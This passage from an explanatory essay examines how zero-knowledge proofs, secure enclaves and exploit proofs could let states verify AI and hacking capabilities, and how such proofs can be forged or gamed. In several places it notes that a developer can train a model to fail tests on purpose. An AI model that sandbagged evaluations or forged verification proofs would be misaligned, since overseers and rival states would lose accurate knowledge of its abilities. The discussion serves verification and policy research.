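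But the rate is unlikely to hold. The developer can't cut each transcript into 49 pieces and prove them separately, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones through a step called attention, which compares them in pairs. A transcript of 50,000 tokens contains about 1.25 billion pairs to compare, while 49 separate pieces contain only about 26 million. Attention also applies an exponential to the result of each comparison, which takes a lot of computation to prove.

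Proving the longer transcripts should take roughly 25 to 1,200 hours, provided that engineers can extend the method to this length without running out of memory. The upper figure assumes that attention accounts for all the proving time at 1,024 tokens, which would make the longer transcripts take about 49 times as long, but it accounts for only part. Even 1,200 hours would cost less than $4,000. A model with ten times as many active weights might cost ten times as much, which is still trivial for a government. The obstacle for now is that nobody has shown that FlashProve works at this length.

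FlashProve produces its proof after the model has replied, so a customer might act on a forged reply before discovering the forgery. This delay isn't much of a problem in a test, because the verifier can wait a few days for the proofs, as long as the developer has to submit or commit to the answers by the deadline.

The developer would have more reason to worry about the transcripts. If the verifier receives 10 million tokens of a secret model's reasoning, it can study how the model solves problems or train its own model to imitate the secret one, which is called distillation. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that AI companies have accused rivals of distillation in 2026. The developer could avoid this by keeping the reasoning in the witness and revealing only the final answers. It could also put the marking program inside the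 proof and reveal only the score, but that would work only for questions that a program can mark.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can tie an answer to a model with much less computation. It is a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the developer loads a program and a set of weights, the chip computes a hash of them, runs the model, and signs a statement that contains the hash and the output. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. The chip does little more than run the model, so its overhead is far below the 70-fold overhead of a FlashProve proof.

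An enclave can also hide the questions from the developer's staff, because the verifier encrypts them so that only the enclave can read them. With FlashProve, whoever produces the proof has to know the question. The difference could matter a great deal in a test of hacking ability, where the most convincing question might be a piece of the rival's own software. The rival would hardly want to give that to the state threatening it.

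However, the developer has the chip in its own building, where it could physically attack it. noze notes that Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, and a state trying to bluff a rival could afford to mount one. If the state extracted the signing key from one genuine chip, it could sign false statements about any model. Wang adds that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

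A rival state would also have to trust the chip maker. If the United States used Nvidia chips to prove something to China, Chinese officials would need to believe that an American company had not given its government a signing key or a hidden way to alter the result. It is hard to see what evidence could persuade them. They could insist on a Chinese chip, but then the Americans would have to load their most valuable weights onto it. Warhead inspections that use information barriers face the same dilemma.

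Researchers are looking for designs that need less trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, published a first outline of one in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The paper's author wants critics to find the flaws on paper before anyone tries to break the system in a laboratory.

Enclaves are more useful if the verifier relies on them only to keep its questions secret. The developer could run both the model and the FlashProve prover inside an enclave. If the developer broke into the enclave, it would see the questions, but it still couldn't fake the score, because the verifier would also check the zero-knowledge proof. The verifier would have to leave out any questions that were too sensitive to reveal.

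### What a proved score leaves open

A valid proof of a model's score can still mislead if the developer saw some of the questions in advance. The commitment prevents the developer from changing the model after it receives the questions, but not from training on questions it obtained earlier, perhaps by spying on the people who wrote them. Suppose the model can really solve 40 per cent of such problems, but the developer obtained 60 of the 200 questions and trained the model on them before committing. The model would solve those 60 and about 56 of the other 140, for a score of 58 per cent, and every proof would be valid. The verifier can reduce the risk by writing more questions than it needs and choosing among them at random after the commitment, or by having a computer generate questions at that point if the subject allows.

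Tool use leaves a bigger gap. A model that looks for flaws in software runs programs, reads their output and tries again, often hundreds of times. FlashProve proves what the weights did with a given input, but not where the input came from. If the transcript includes what is supposed to be a testing program's output, a person could have written it and included a hint.

The developer could also prove the tools' work by running them in a zkVM, but this would be very slow for large programs. The verifier could instead run the tools on its own computers and send the results to the model. That would keep hidden helpers out, but the verifier would see every command the model gave and so learn much of its method. A developer that wanted to keep the method secret might have to settle for a test without tools, in which the model would probably do worse.

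A high score on fresh questions shows that the model has at least that much ability, but a low score shows very little, because the developer may have chosen poor instructions or trained the model to fail. 孙 describes Anthropic's suggestion that a developer could prove that a model used at least a million tokens examining a software patch and found no flaws. The proof would show that the model made the attempt, but not that it used its full ability. A coercer wants to look strong, so its rival can at least believe a high score, but can't assume that the score is the limit of what the model can do.

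A proved test score is also an imperfect guide to success in a real operation. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 60 per cent of test programs, and an attack on a power grid requires five such successes in a row. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and less often if defenders notice the first attempt and change their systems. But an attacker who needs only one way into any of a thousand companies could manage with a success rate far below 60 per cent. The same proved score could therefore overstate one threat and understate another, and the rival would have to judge which it faced.

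## Can a proof be trusted if the prover can break cryptography?

A verifier who accepts an argument assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography behind it. This assumption is safe for most provers. But a state with a lead in AI may have found attacks nobody else knows about, and it could use them to forge proofs of abilities it doesn't have.

Google's quantum proof is an extreme example because the secret circuit was part of a design for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, and the final proof was a Groth16 zkSNARK, which is sound only if elliptic-curve cryptography is secure. Google's researchers noted that the machine they described could therefore forge the proof.

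A Groth16 proof consists of three points on a curve, which stand for three hidden numbers, A, B and C. The verifier can't see the numbers, but a mathematical tool called a pairing lets it check that

A × B = K + C × D.

D is a secret number from the system's setup, and K depends on the setup and the statement. The people who run the setup are supposed to destroy its secret numbers. An honest prover makes its points by combining published ones, and as far as anyone knows, it can satisfy the equation only with a witness. A prover that can break elliptic curves can instead work out K and D from the published points. If K is 20 and D is 5, it can choose 6 for A and 10 for B, and then C must be 8.

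The simulator for Groth16 makes its fake proofs in the same way, using the secret numbers from the setup. Simulated proofs look exactly like real ones, which is why Groth16 hides the witness and why nobody could spot such a forgery by examining the file.

This does little to weaken Google's claim. Barring software bugs and a dishonest setup, a valid proof means that Google either had the circuit or could already break elliptic curves, which would be even more alarming. The possibility of forgery weakens other claims more. If a state uses Groth16 to prove its model's score on a hacking test, a rival can't tell from a valid proof whether the model earned the score or the state can break elliptic curves.

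### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA listed several cryptographic methods to find and remove but didn't call any broken.

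Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The public had to rely mostly on people who vouched for the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he wouldn't identify the algorithms either. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had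 received a briefing. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, according to Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

The companies' actions were better evidence than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they brought this forward to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just to support a bluff.

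Outsiders tried to work out the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA had told operators to look for pairing-based cryptography and every elliptic curve except two large ones, but not for RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already recommended the larger curves and RSA in earlier guidance. Tsai quotes Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a trusted source that P-256 was broken, though to a cryptographer "broken" may only mean weaker than promised.

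In a wilder guess, orthonormal (2026) suggested in *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* that AI had found a method, efficient at least in theory, for factoring or for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin fell to a two-year low.

By 8 December, the New York Times had reported that the weakness involved elliptic curves and that, according to one source, only a weaker version seemed to be exposed (cited in Stone, 2026, *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*). Stone adds that the Ethereum Foundation had called one curve, BN254, insecure. SP1, the zkVM Google used, normally relies on BN254 for its Groth16 proofs. Google's proofs date from the spring, before the reported discoveries, so they are still some evidence for its claim. A new proof on the same curve would be much weaker evidence.

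Neither the companies nor the agencies published a solved challenge, a zero-knowledge proof or even a hash of the findings. Publishing a hash would have taken almost no effort and would have let them show later that the findings existed by December. There seems to have been no prominent call for such a proof. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, but he proposed that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them speak.

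A proof may have seemed unnecessary because the announcements were meant to persuade system owners to upgrade, and many owners were willing to take the NSA's word. A rival government would be much less willing, and would have a new reason to doubt any elliptic-curve proof from an American laboratory because it wouldn't know what the laboratory's unreleased models could break.

That uncertainty may last. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had stopped the laboratories' research on breaking cryptography and proposed rules for resuming it, including security clearances and a first look at any findings. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Axios as reporting that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Keeping the work secret makes it harder to steal, but also leaves other countries less able to judge which proofs they can trust.

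### When a random test could have supplied the evidence

The companies could have proved their claim by solving random problems only if the attack was practical enough to run. In July, Anthropic's attack on the signature scheme HAWK was practical enough at a small size. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview recovered working signing keys from two public keys for HAWK-256, a small version for challenges, in a few hours on one server. Anyone could have tested Anthropic with another HAWK-256 public key. The attack was not practical against full-size HAWK because it still takes exponential time. Anthropic says in *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that doubling the key size would restore the intended security.

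On the same day, Anthropic announced another result, which it could not have demonstrated this way. It had improved the best attack on a form of AES, a widely used encryption method, weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attacker must choose 2¹⁰⁵ messages and collect their encrypted versions. Even at a billion billion messages a second, that would take more than a million years, so the only way to check such a claim is to check the reasoning behind it.

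The December weakness may lie somewhere in between. The best known general attack on an N-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^(N/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on speculation that a new algorithm needs only about 2^(N/3), which would be 2⁸⁵ for P-256. Even this faster attack wouldn't let anyone break a P-256 key in a public test. A team once used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for six months to break a 112-bit curve, which took about 2⁵⁷ steps. 2⁸⁵ steps would be about 270 million times as much work.

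If the rumour is right, the companies could still have used a smaller curve. On a 160-bit curve, the old method takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, roughly 8 million times as many as the PlayStation calculation. The rumoured method would take about 2⁵³ steps, less than a tenth of the PlayStation total. A correct answer within a week would be strong evidence of a new method.

The organisers could hash that evening's lottery numbers to get a random point on the curve and use it as the public key. Nobody would know the private key in advance, and the public key would be practically certain not to belong to a bank, so the test wouldn't need Yung's precaution of making the verifier prove that it already knows the answer. The company could publish the private key it found, and anyone could check it.

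This plan assumes that the company has a working program, which it may not, and that each step of the new method takes fairly little computation. Tsai quotes Marin Ivezic, a writer on quantum security, whose unnamed sources said that the laboratory needed at least six months to demonstrate the attack. Ivezic had not seen the work himself. That estimate would put the earliest demonstration around June 2027.

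Without a working program, the company could have tried Blum's approach and proved in zero-knowledge that it had a formal proof of the algorithm's speed. But code-breaking algorithms often rely on unproven assumptions that seem to hold in practice. In that case, the company would not have a complete formal proof.

A test or a formal proof would also have revealed more than the companies wanted to say. The choice of problem would have confirmed that the weakness was in elliptic curves, and the size of the curve would have suggested how fast the attack was. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) asks what else the attacker needs besides the public key, such as many signatures from the same device or a huge table calculated in advance. A test that supplied only a public key would have revealed part of the answer.

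### Bugs that an AI finds first

A prover with better AI can look for mistakes in the software, so it may not need to break any mathematics. In July 2026, zkSecurity reported that its AI auditing tool, zkao, had found a critical flaw in OpenVM, a widely used zkVM. According to *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), the flaw was in a library for programs running inside the zkVM, and OpenVM's own proof system was sound.

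Programs use the library to check equations between pairings, for example when verifying a Groth16 proof or a digital signature. To save work, the library lets the prover supply a scaling factor that makes the two sides match. The factor is supposed to come from a restricted set of numbers that can't affect the answer, but the library didn't check this.

A similar step can check whether two numbers are equal apart from their sign. The prover supplies a factor of 1 or −1, and the verifier multiplies one number by it and compares the result with the other. If the verifier doesn't check that the factor is 1 or −1, the prover can supply 4 and "show" that 3 and 12 are equal apart from their sign. In the same way, a dishonest prover could make the OpenVM library accept any pairing equation, and the zkVM would then produce a valid proof that the program had accepted it.

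The tool scanned OpenVM for more than nine and a half hours and returned many possible bugs. Human reviewers picked out this one and confirmed that an attacker could exploit it. Simpler set-ups with several commercial models had labelled other findings critical, but none of those was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham think the simpler set-ups struggled because a zkVM's parts depend heavily on one another, so combining parts that are each secure can still create a flaw. OpenVM's developers fixed the bug in version 1.6.0. The series, *AI meets Cryptography*, also covers seven confirmed bugs in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from Cloudflare.

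Public audits like these make proofs safer if whoever finds the bugs reports them. A state that found the OpenVM flaw first could have kept it secret and used it to prove whatever it liked. The verifier could run its own audit, but if the state really has much better AI, that audit is more likely to miss flaws the state has found. So the stronger the state's claim to an AI lead, the less the verifier should trust complicated software that only the two of them have examined.

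### Ways to make forgery harder

Replacing elliptic curves with hashes would remove the assumption that looks weakest after December. Hash-based proofs don't need secret numbers from a setup, and a quantum computer would help a forger only modestly. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who in July welcomed AI's progress in code-breaking unless it defeats every hard problem or we turn out to live in "Minicrypt". Minicrypt is a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. Groth16 would be useless there, but Blum's protocol would still work because it needs only one-way functions. Hash-based proofs would probably work too.

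A hash-based proof typically takes up hundreds of kilobytes, compared with a few hundred bytes for a Groth16 proof, but that is no obstacle for a government. A more serious problem is that a hash-based proof is still an argument, so a prover that secretly broke the hash function could forge it. Many hash-based systems use new hash functions that are convenient for proofs but have been studied much less than the standard ones. A cautious verifier would insist on a standard hash function and accept a slower proof.

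An interactive proof can be sound against any prover, however powerful. Blum's protocol is sound in this sense if even unlimited computing power wouldn't let the prover open a commitment to two different values. No mathematical breakthrough could then improve the prover's odds of cheating. But the verifier's coin tosses must be truly random. Real coins are safer than software, because a prover that can break codes might predict the software's output and know each request in advance.

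Such proofs can be impractically large. Google's program simulated up to 17 million operations on each of 9,024 inputs, or about 150 billion operations in total. If each operation added one point to the graph in Blum's protocol, a single round would need more than 10²² boxes, because there is a box for every pair of points. In later interactive proofs, the number of boxes is roughly proportional to the number of operations, but each round would still need at least 150 billion. Short proofs of large computations generally require the verifier to assume some limit on the prover's computing power. Interactive proofs also require a live session with the prover, which convinces only people who know that the coin tosses were fair.

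The verifier could also demand several proofs of the same statement, such as one based on elliptic curves, one on hashes and one on lattices, which underlie the main post-quantum standards. A forger would have to defeat all three. However, each added proof also increases the risk to the prover's secret, which leaks if any one of the proofs fails to hide it.

Several independent checking programs give similar protection against bugs without adding to this risk. If three programs each had an independent 10 per cent chance of containing an exploitable bug, a forged proof that had to fool all three would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. In practice the bugs might not be independent, since programmers working from the same specification can make the same mistake. Even three perfect checkers would have accepted the forged version of Google's proof, because the error was in the program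 that the proof was about.

Formal verification, as in FlashProve's slow checker, can rule out many programming mistakes. It is most useful when it covers the whole chain, including the program inside the zkVM and how the parts fit together. But it can't protect a system whose mathematical assumptions are false. A theorem about a Groth16 verifier starts from the assumption that elliptic curves are secure, and a prover that can break the curves can forge a proof that bug-free software will accept.

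### Lasting soundness or lasting secrecy

The verifier would prefer a proof that is sound against any prover, but this usually puts the prover's secret at risk. Cryptographic commitments that bind any prover can't hide their contents from unlimited computing power, so the verifier can store them until it has enough power to open them. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later.

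The prover would prefer a commitment that hides its message forever. A hash-based commitment can come close to this if its random number is much longer than the hash. With a 256-bit hash and a 512-bit random number, about 2²⁵⁶ random numbers would make the message "yes" match a given hash, and about as many would make "no" match it. Even someone who could list them all could not tell which message the prover had chosen. But a prover who could find such numbers could commit to "yes" and later open the commitment as "no".

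Some statements can be proved without this conflict. In Yung's protocol, the proof that a party knows a square root is sound against any prover and reveals nothing to any verifier, although a verifier with enough computing power could work out the root from the number itself. For NP statements in general, cryptographers don't expect to find proofs that are both unconditionally sound and unconditionally secret, because such proofs would contradict widely held beliefs about which problems are hard.

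Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* loosens a related restriction by changing the definition of zero-knowledge. Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren showed in 1994 that a zero-knowledge proof cannot, in general, consist of a single message with no setup, and that it must leave some chance of accepting a false statement. Under Ilango's definition, a simulator no longer has to exist, but a chosen system of logic, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, must contain no short proof that a simulator doesn't exist. This preserves most of the practical benefits of zero-knowledge.

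Under Ilango's definition, the prover can send a single message, and a false statement has no valid proof, so even the most powerful AI could not forge one. The verifier can also pass the message on to convince others, which a coercer might like. But the construction depends on several unproved conjectures, and it protects the secret only against adversaries with limited computing power. If someone later breaks the cryptography, a stored copy of the message could reveal the secret.

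When only one side can have a permanent guarantee, there is a good case for giving it to the verifier. The verifier has no reliable way to find out what the prover's best AI can break, but the prover can at least have that AI attack the boxes before using them, and choose a design that survives. The prover can also use much longer keys than usual, which would protect against an improvement like the rumoured one for elliptic curves, though not against a complete break. The prover also may not need to keep the secret forever. If the proof concerns a software flaw that the rival will probably fix within two years, it hardly matters whether someone can open the boxes in twenty. A warhead design might need protection for much longer.

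Both sides can have a lasting guarantee if the prover can send two representatives who can't communicate during the test. The representatives agree on their random choices beforehand, and the verifier questions them separately and compares their answers. One representative's answers commit it to the secret, and the other doesn't know what the first was asked, so they can't coordinate a lie. Cryptographers have known since 1988 that this works for every NP statement without any assumption about computing power.

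Physicists tested the idea in 2021 by proving that a graph could be coloured with three colours. They placed the two provers at least 60 metres apart and required answers too quickly for a signal to pass between them, even at the speed of light. The proof took about a second. A state could use the same arrangement in a rival's embassy or on neutral ground, but the graph was tiny compared with what a proof about a language model would require.

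## Which capabilities can be proved in this way, and which cannot?

Cryptography can prove a capability only if the two sides can write a program that checks for success. The program must receive everything it needs as data, and both sides must agree that passing the check amounts to having the capability.

Code-breaking meets these conditions easily, since a program can check the result by multiplying the factors of a number or decrypting a message with the key. Exploiting a flaw in specific software also qualifies, because a computer can run the software to test the exploit. A check is harder to write for a newly designed molecule, and harder still for a military campaign plan. Disabling an air defence may be the hardest case, because success depends on radars, missiles and crews that no program contains.

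### Proving that a program has a flaw

An exploit is an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. A state could use an exploit against a rival's software to show that it works, but the rival could then record the input and fix the flaw. People who sell exploits often make a video instead, in which the program does something that should be impossible, such as opening the computer's calculator. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* that a seller can easily manipulate a video, and that it doesn't show which software was really running.

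DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to replace such evidence with zero-knowledge proofs. Its call for proposals, *Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE)* (2019), explains that the US government had struggled to make verifiable statements about its cyber capabilities without releasing sensitive information. DARPA's *Generating Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Defense Capabilities* (2019) also gives verifying a military capability as a possible use. DARPA was willing to consider proofs that took a day on powerful computers, which would be impractical for a cryptocurrency payment.

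Suppose an electronic lock reserves 16 bytes of memory for the password a visitor types, and uses the next byte to record whether the door should open. If the program doesn't check the password's length, a visitor can type 17 bytes and put a 1 in that next byte, which opens the door. A prover who has found this trick can use the following method to prove that it works.

1. The two sides agree on the lock's program, a number of steps, and a condition that should be impossible, such as the door opening for an input that isn't the password.
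2. The prover runs the program on its secret input and records every instruction and every value that the program reads from memory or writes to it.
3. The prover commits to this record and proves in zero-knowledge that each step follows the processor's rules and that the impossible condition occurs.

Memory is the difficult part to check because a program may read a value that it wrote a million steps earlier, and searching the whole record for every read would take too long. The prover therefore supplies a second copy of the memory operations, sorted by address and then by time. If the lock's program writes 0 to address 17 at step 3 and next uses that address at step 90, the two entries are adjacent in the sorted copy. Comparing them exposes a prover who falsely claims that the program read a 1 at step 90.

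The prover must also show that the two copies contain the same entries. A standard method is to pick a random number z, subtract each entry from z, and multiply the results. If z is 10, the lists (3, 7, 5) and (5, 3, 7) both give 105, but (3, 7, 6) gives 84. As in the check on matrix multiplication, the prover must commit to both lists before it learns z.

Within a year or so, two teams could prove that a vulnerability existed without disclosing it, according to DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021). The company Galois took about eight minutes to prove a known flaw in GRIT, a program that converts images for the Game Boy Advance. Trail of Bits, which later forged Google's proof, proved that it could open a smart lock without revealing how. The lock used the MSP430, a small processor common in household and industrial devices.

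Galois later built *Cheesecloth* (2023), which handles larger programs written in common languages. The company tested it on known flaws, including Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that the OpenSSL proof took almost three days in April 2022 and less than eight hours in March 2024. The time for a proof about the video software FFmpeg fell from 1 hour 47 minutes to about 10 minutes, and for the GRIT proof from 17 minutes to a minute and a half.

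A bug isn't necessarily useful to an attacker, since it might only make the program read the wrong part of its memory and crash. Green and colleagues therefore proved that they had complete exploits for compiled MSP430 programs. In one kind of proof, the two sides agree on an arbitrary memory address and the prover shows that it can make the processor jump there, which usually means an attacker can run its own code. In another, the prover shows that it can make the program perform a forbidden operation, such as turning on a device's microphone.

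Their system proved 216 instructions a second and produced 119 kilobytes of proof for each instruction. Proving an exploit that ran for 100,000 instructions would take about 8 minutes and produce 12 gigabytes of proof. Proving one that ran for a second on a processor executing a billion instructions a second would take almost two months and produce 119 terabytes. The zkVMs of 2026 have largely removed this obstacle. Google's proof, for example, covered up to 150 billion simulated operations.

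### Choosing the right condition

Green and colleagues warn that a badly chosen statement can produce a valid but meaningless proof. For example, anyone who knows the password can prove "I know an input that opens this lock", even if they cannot bypass the lock.

Defences that use randomness cause a subtler problem, because a valid proof may not show how often an exploit works. Many computers load a program at a different place in memory each time so that attackers can't predict where anything is. Suppose there are 256 possible places and an exploit works for only one of them. If the prover chooses the place, the proof can be valid even though 255 out of 256 real attacks would fail. Using a hash to choose the place doesn't prevent this, because the prover can retry in private until the hash gives the one that works. A live verifier can avoid the problem by choosing the place at random and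 repeating the test to measure how often the exploit works.

Some exploits depend on how the hardware physically behaves. In a Row Hammer attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in the next row. The specification of the processor's instructions doesn't cover this effect, so a proof would need a model of the chip's electrical behaviour. Green and colleagues exclude such attacks, along with Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the internal workings of processors.

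Blockchains are at the other extreme. Programs on Ethereum can hold large sums of money, and every computer in the network runs them by exactly the same rules. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that someone who has found a way to drain such a program can prove it under those rules, revealing only a short fingerprint of the blockchain's state before and after the theft. A valid proof guarantees that the theft would work on the real blockchain until something relevant changes, such as the owner moving the money.

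### What the target learns

For most software, the proof has to name the program, and a rival that learns which program is vulnerable can start fixing it. Suppose the rival depends on 1,000 important programs and can thoroughly examine ten of them a month. If it picks at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of examining the vulnerable one in the first month. Once the coercer names the program, all the rival's examiners can work on it. The rival may not need to find the flaw, since it could replace the program or disconnect it from the internet.

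The statement contains other clues. If the impossible condition is a memory error, the rival can concentrate on the code that handles memory. The number of steps is also public, and may suggest how far into the program the flaw lies. The prover can hide this by adding steps that do nothing, though this makes the proof slower. DARPA asked applicants to consider this kind of leakage, noting that merely making a statement about one class of problem narrows interest to that class.

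The people who developed these proofs mostly wanted the owner to fix the flaw. Software companies sometimes ignore private warnings, and publishing an exploit would help criminals. Green and colleagues suggest publishing a proof instead, which would warn users and pressure the company to act. A coercer wants the flaw to stay unfixed, because its threat lasts only as long as the flaw does. Green and colleagues also argue that such proofs don't meaningfully increase a hacker's power to blackmail anyone.

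### Hiding the program in a list

A coercer could reveal less by proving that it can exploit one of the programs on a list without saying which one. Heath and Kolesnikov present an efficient way to do this in *Stacked Garbling for Disjunctive Zero-Knowledge Proofs*.

The verifier turns the check for each program into a garbled circuit, a scrambled version that the prover can run to get a secret code. The prover gets the code for success only if it enters a working exploit. Sending a garbled circuit for every program would take a lot of data, so the verifier combines them into one file, much like adding 5, 9 and 4 and sending only the total, 18. The verifier makes each circuit from a short random seed, and the prover collects the seeds for every program except the one it can exploit. It rebuilds those circuits and removes them from the file, leaving the circuit for the program it can exploit,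 just as 18 − 5 − 4 leaves 9. A technique called oblivious transfer keeps the verifier from learning which seed the prover didn't take, and keeps the prover from taking them all, which would let it cheat.

Heath and Kolesnikov tried this on four pieces of code, each 30 to 50 lines, one of which had a memory bug. The proof took 0.15 seconds and used 1.5 megabytes of data. The amount of data depends only on the longest piece of code, not on the number of pieces. But both sides must still do computations for every piece. *Batchman and Robin* (Yang, Heath and colleagues, 2024) also notes this limitation in earlier work on such proofs.

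A list of 100 programs would make the rival's search harder, but perhaps not by enough. If an audit cost $50,000 per program, checking all 100 would cost $5 million, which is cheap for a government that fears an attack on its power grid. AI tools that find bugs make such audits cheaper.

The list also weakens the threat. If 99 of the programs control power stations and the other runs a museum's website, the proof shows only that the coercer can attack one of the 100, which could be the museum's website. If any program on the list had a publicly known flaw, the proof would be worthless, because anyone could produce it. The rival would therefore want to approve the list, but that would tell the coercer which software the rival uses.

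Repeating the threat would reveal more. Suppose the rival replaces 50 of the 100 programs and asks for a new proof about the updated list. If the coercer can't provide one, the flaw was probably in one of the replaced programs, and if it can, the flaw is probably in one of the other 50. Continuing this way, the rival could identify the program in about seven rounds. The coercer could refuse to answer, but the rival might then conclude that the exploit no longer worked.

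A coercer could show that it is good at finding software flaws, without naming any of the rival's software, by taking a test. The rival would write new programs, hide a flaw in each, and see whether the coercer could find and exploit the flaws. As in Yung's factoring test, the rival would know the answers in advance, so it would learn nothing about its own systems. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those left in software that experts have examined for years, so a good score might lead the rival to overestimate the danger.

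### When the check is a simulation

The smart-lock proof showed that the processor would send the signal to open the lock, but not that the bolt would move. The difference is minor for a lock, but for many other physical effects, most of the difficulty is in showing that the effect would occur. A computer can only check this in a simulation, so the proof convinces only someone who accepts the simulator.

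Suppose a company claims to have designed a molecule that binds tightly to a certain protein. Programs can estimate how tightly a molecule will bind, so the company could prove in zero-knowledge that its secret molecule gets a high score. But the estimates are sometimes wrong, and the company can search for molecules that exploit the errors. If the program wrongly approves one useless molecule in a million, a company that tries a billion will find about a thousand. Google's quantum proof had the same problem, and Trail of Bits found a circuit that satisfied the simulator but couldn't exist. A laboratory test would be more convincing, but the laboratory could discover the molecule's structure by analysing the sample. To prevent this, the two sides would need something like the sealed measurements used for warheads.

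For a military campaign, the simulator would be a war game. A general could prove that a secret plan defeats the computer's defending army, but that would be weak evidence that the plan would work against a real opponent, who may have reserves the program doesn't include and can change tactics during the fight. The two sides could instead play many games against each other. This would test their skill on new problems each time, though skill at the game may differ from skill at war, and each game would show the loser how the winner fights.

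With an air defence, there is also the question of who supplies the simulator. The attacker could build one from what its spies have learned about the rival's radars, but showing it to the rival would reveal what the spies know. If the attacker kept the simulator secret, the rival would learn only that an unknown plan had succeeded in an unknown simulator. The rival could build a much more accurate simulator of its own defences, but it would be foolish to give that to the attacker. The two sides might agree on a simulator based on public information, but if it left out one of the rival's backup radars, the rival would have good reason to ignore the result.

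The attacker could still prove part of its capability. If the attack relied on a flaw in the software that runs the radars, the attacker could prove that it had an exploit for that software. It would not have to simulate missiles and crews, but the rival would learn which software to fix.

### At least this much, or no more than this

Every proof described so far establishes a lower bound on what the prover can do. A state that proves it has one exploit may have a hundred others. Proving an upper bound, that the state can do no more than a certain thing, is much harder. Upper bounds matter when a state promises to limit its capabilities or claims to have given one up.

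The difficulty is partly logical, since one input can show that a program has a flaw but cannot show that it has none. A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a program is free of a certain kind of flaw, and the Galois team wanted to extend its methods to such claims. But such a proof concerns one program, which the prover can commit to in advance. A claim about everything a state can do also covers models, exploits and weapons that the state has not committed to and may have hidden.

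Testing doesn't solve this problem for AI, because a developer can make a model perform badly on purpose. One alternative is to limit the computing power used to train the model. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, so this roughly limits ability, though the limit gradually becomes less effective as training methods improve. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on developers to report the number honestly.

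### Proofs of training

Provable inference shows that a committed model gave a particular answer, while a proof of training shows how the developer made the model. In the usual version, the developer commits to the training data and the finished model, then proves in zero knowledge that an agreed training procedure produces that model from that data.

This leaves room for cheating, because training involves random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the data. A developer can train many models with different random seeds, pick the one it prefers, and give a valid proof for it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 seeds and found that choosing among the resulting models could reverse up to 13.4 per cent of the predictions that a reference model had made with confidence.

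Their solution is to ignore how the developer trained the model and prove that the result is close to the best possible one. Training tries to minimise a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest when w is 3. If the developer's model has w = 3.1, the slope of the loss there is 0.2. The slope of this curve changes by 2 for each unit of w, so the lowest point must be 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 away. The verifier can work out this distance without being told where the lowest point is. For models with many weights, the general rule is

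distance from the best model ≤ (size of the slope) ÷ λ,

where λ is the strength of a standard penalty that discourages large weights. The penalty guarantees that the slope changes at least this fast.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, using two simple kinds of binary classifier. Models that passed the check matched nearly all of the best model's confident predictions. The proof was also much smaller because it doesn't have to repeat the training. However, the method requires a loss with a single lowest point, which ordinary training of a large language model doesn't have.

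In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published a design for proving the training of large language models. It would work like this:

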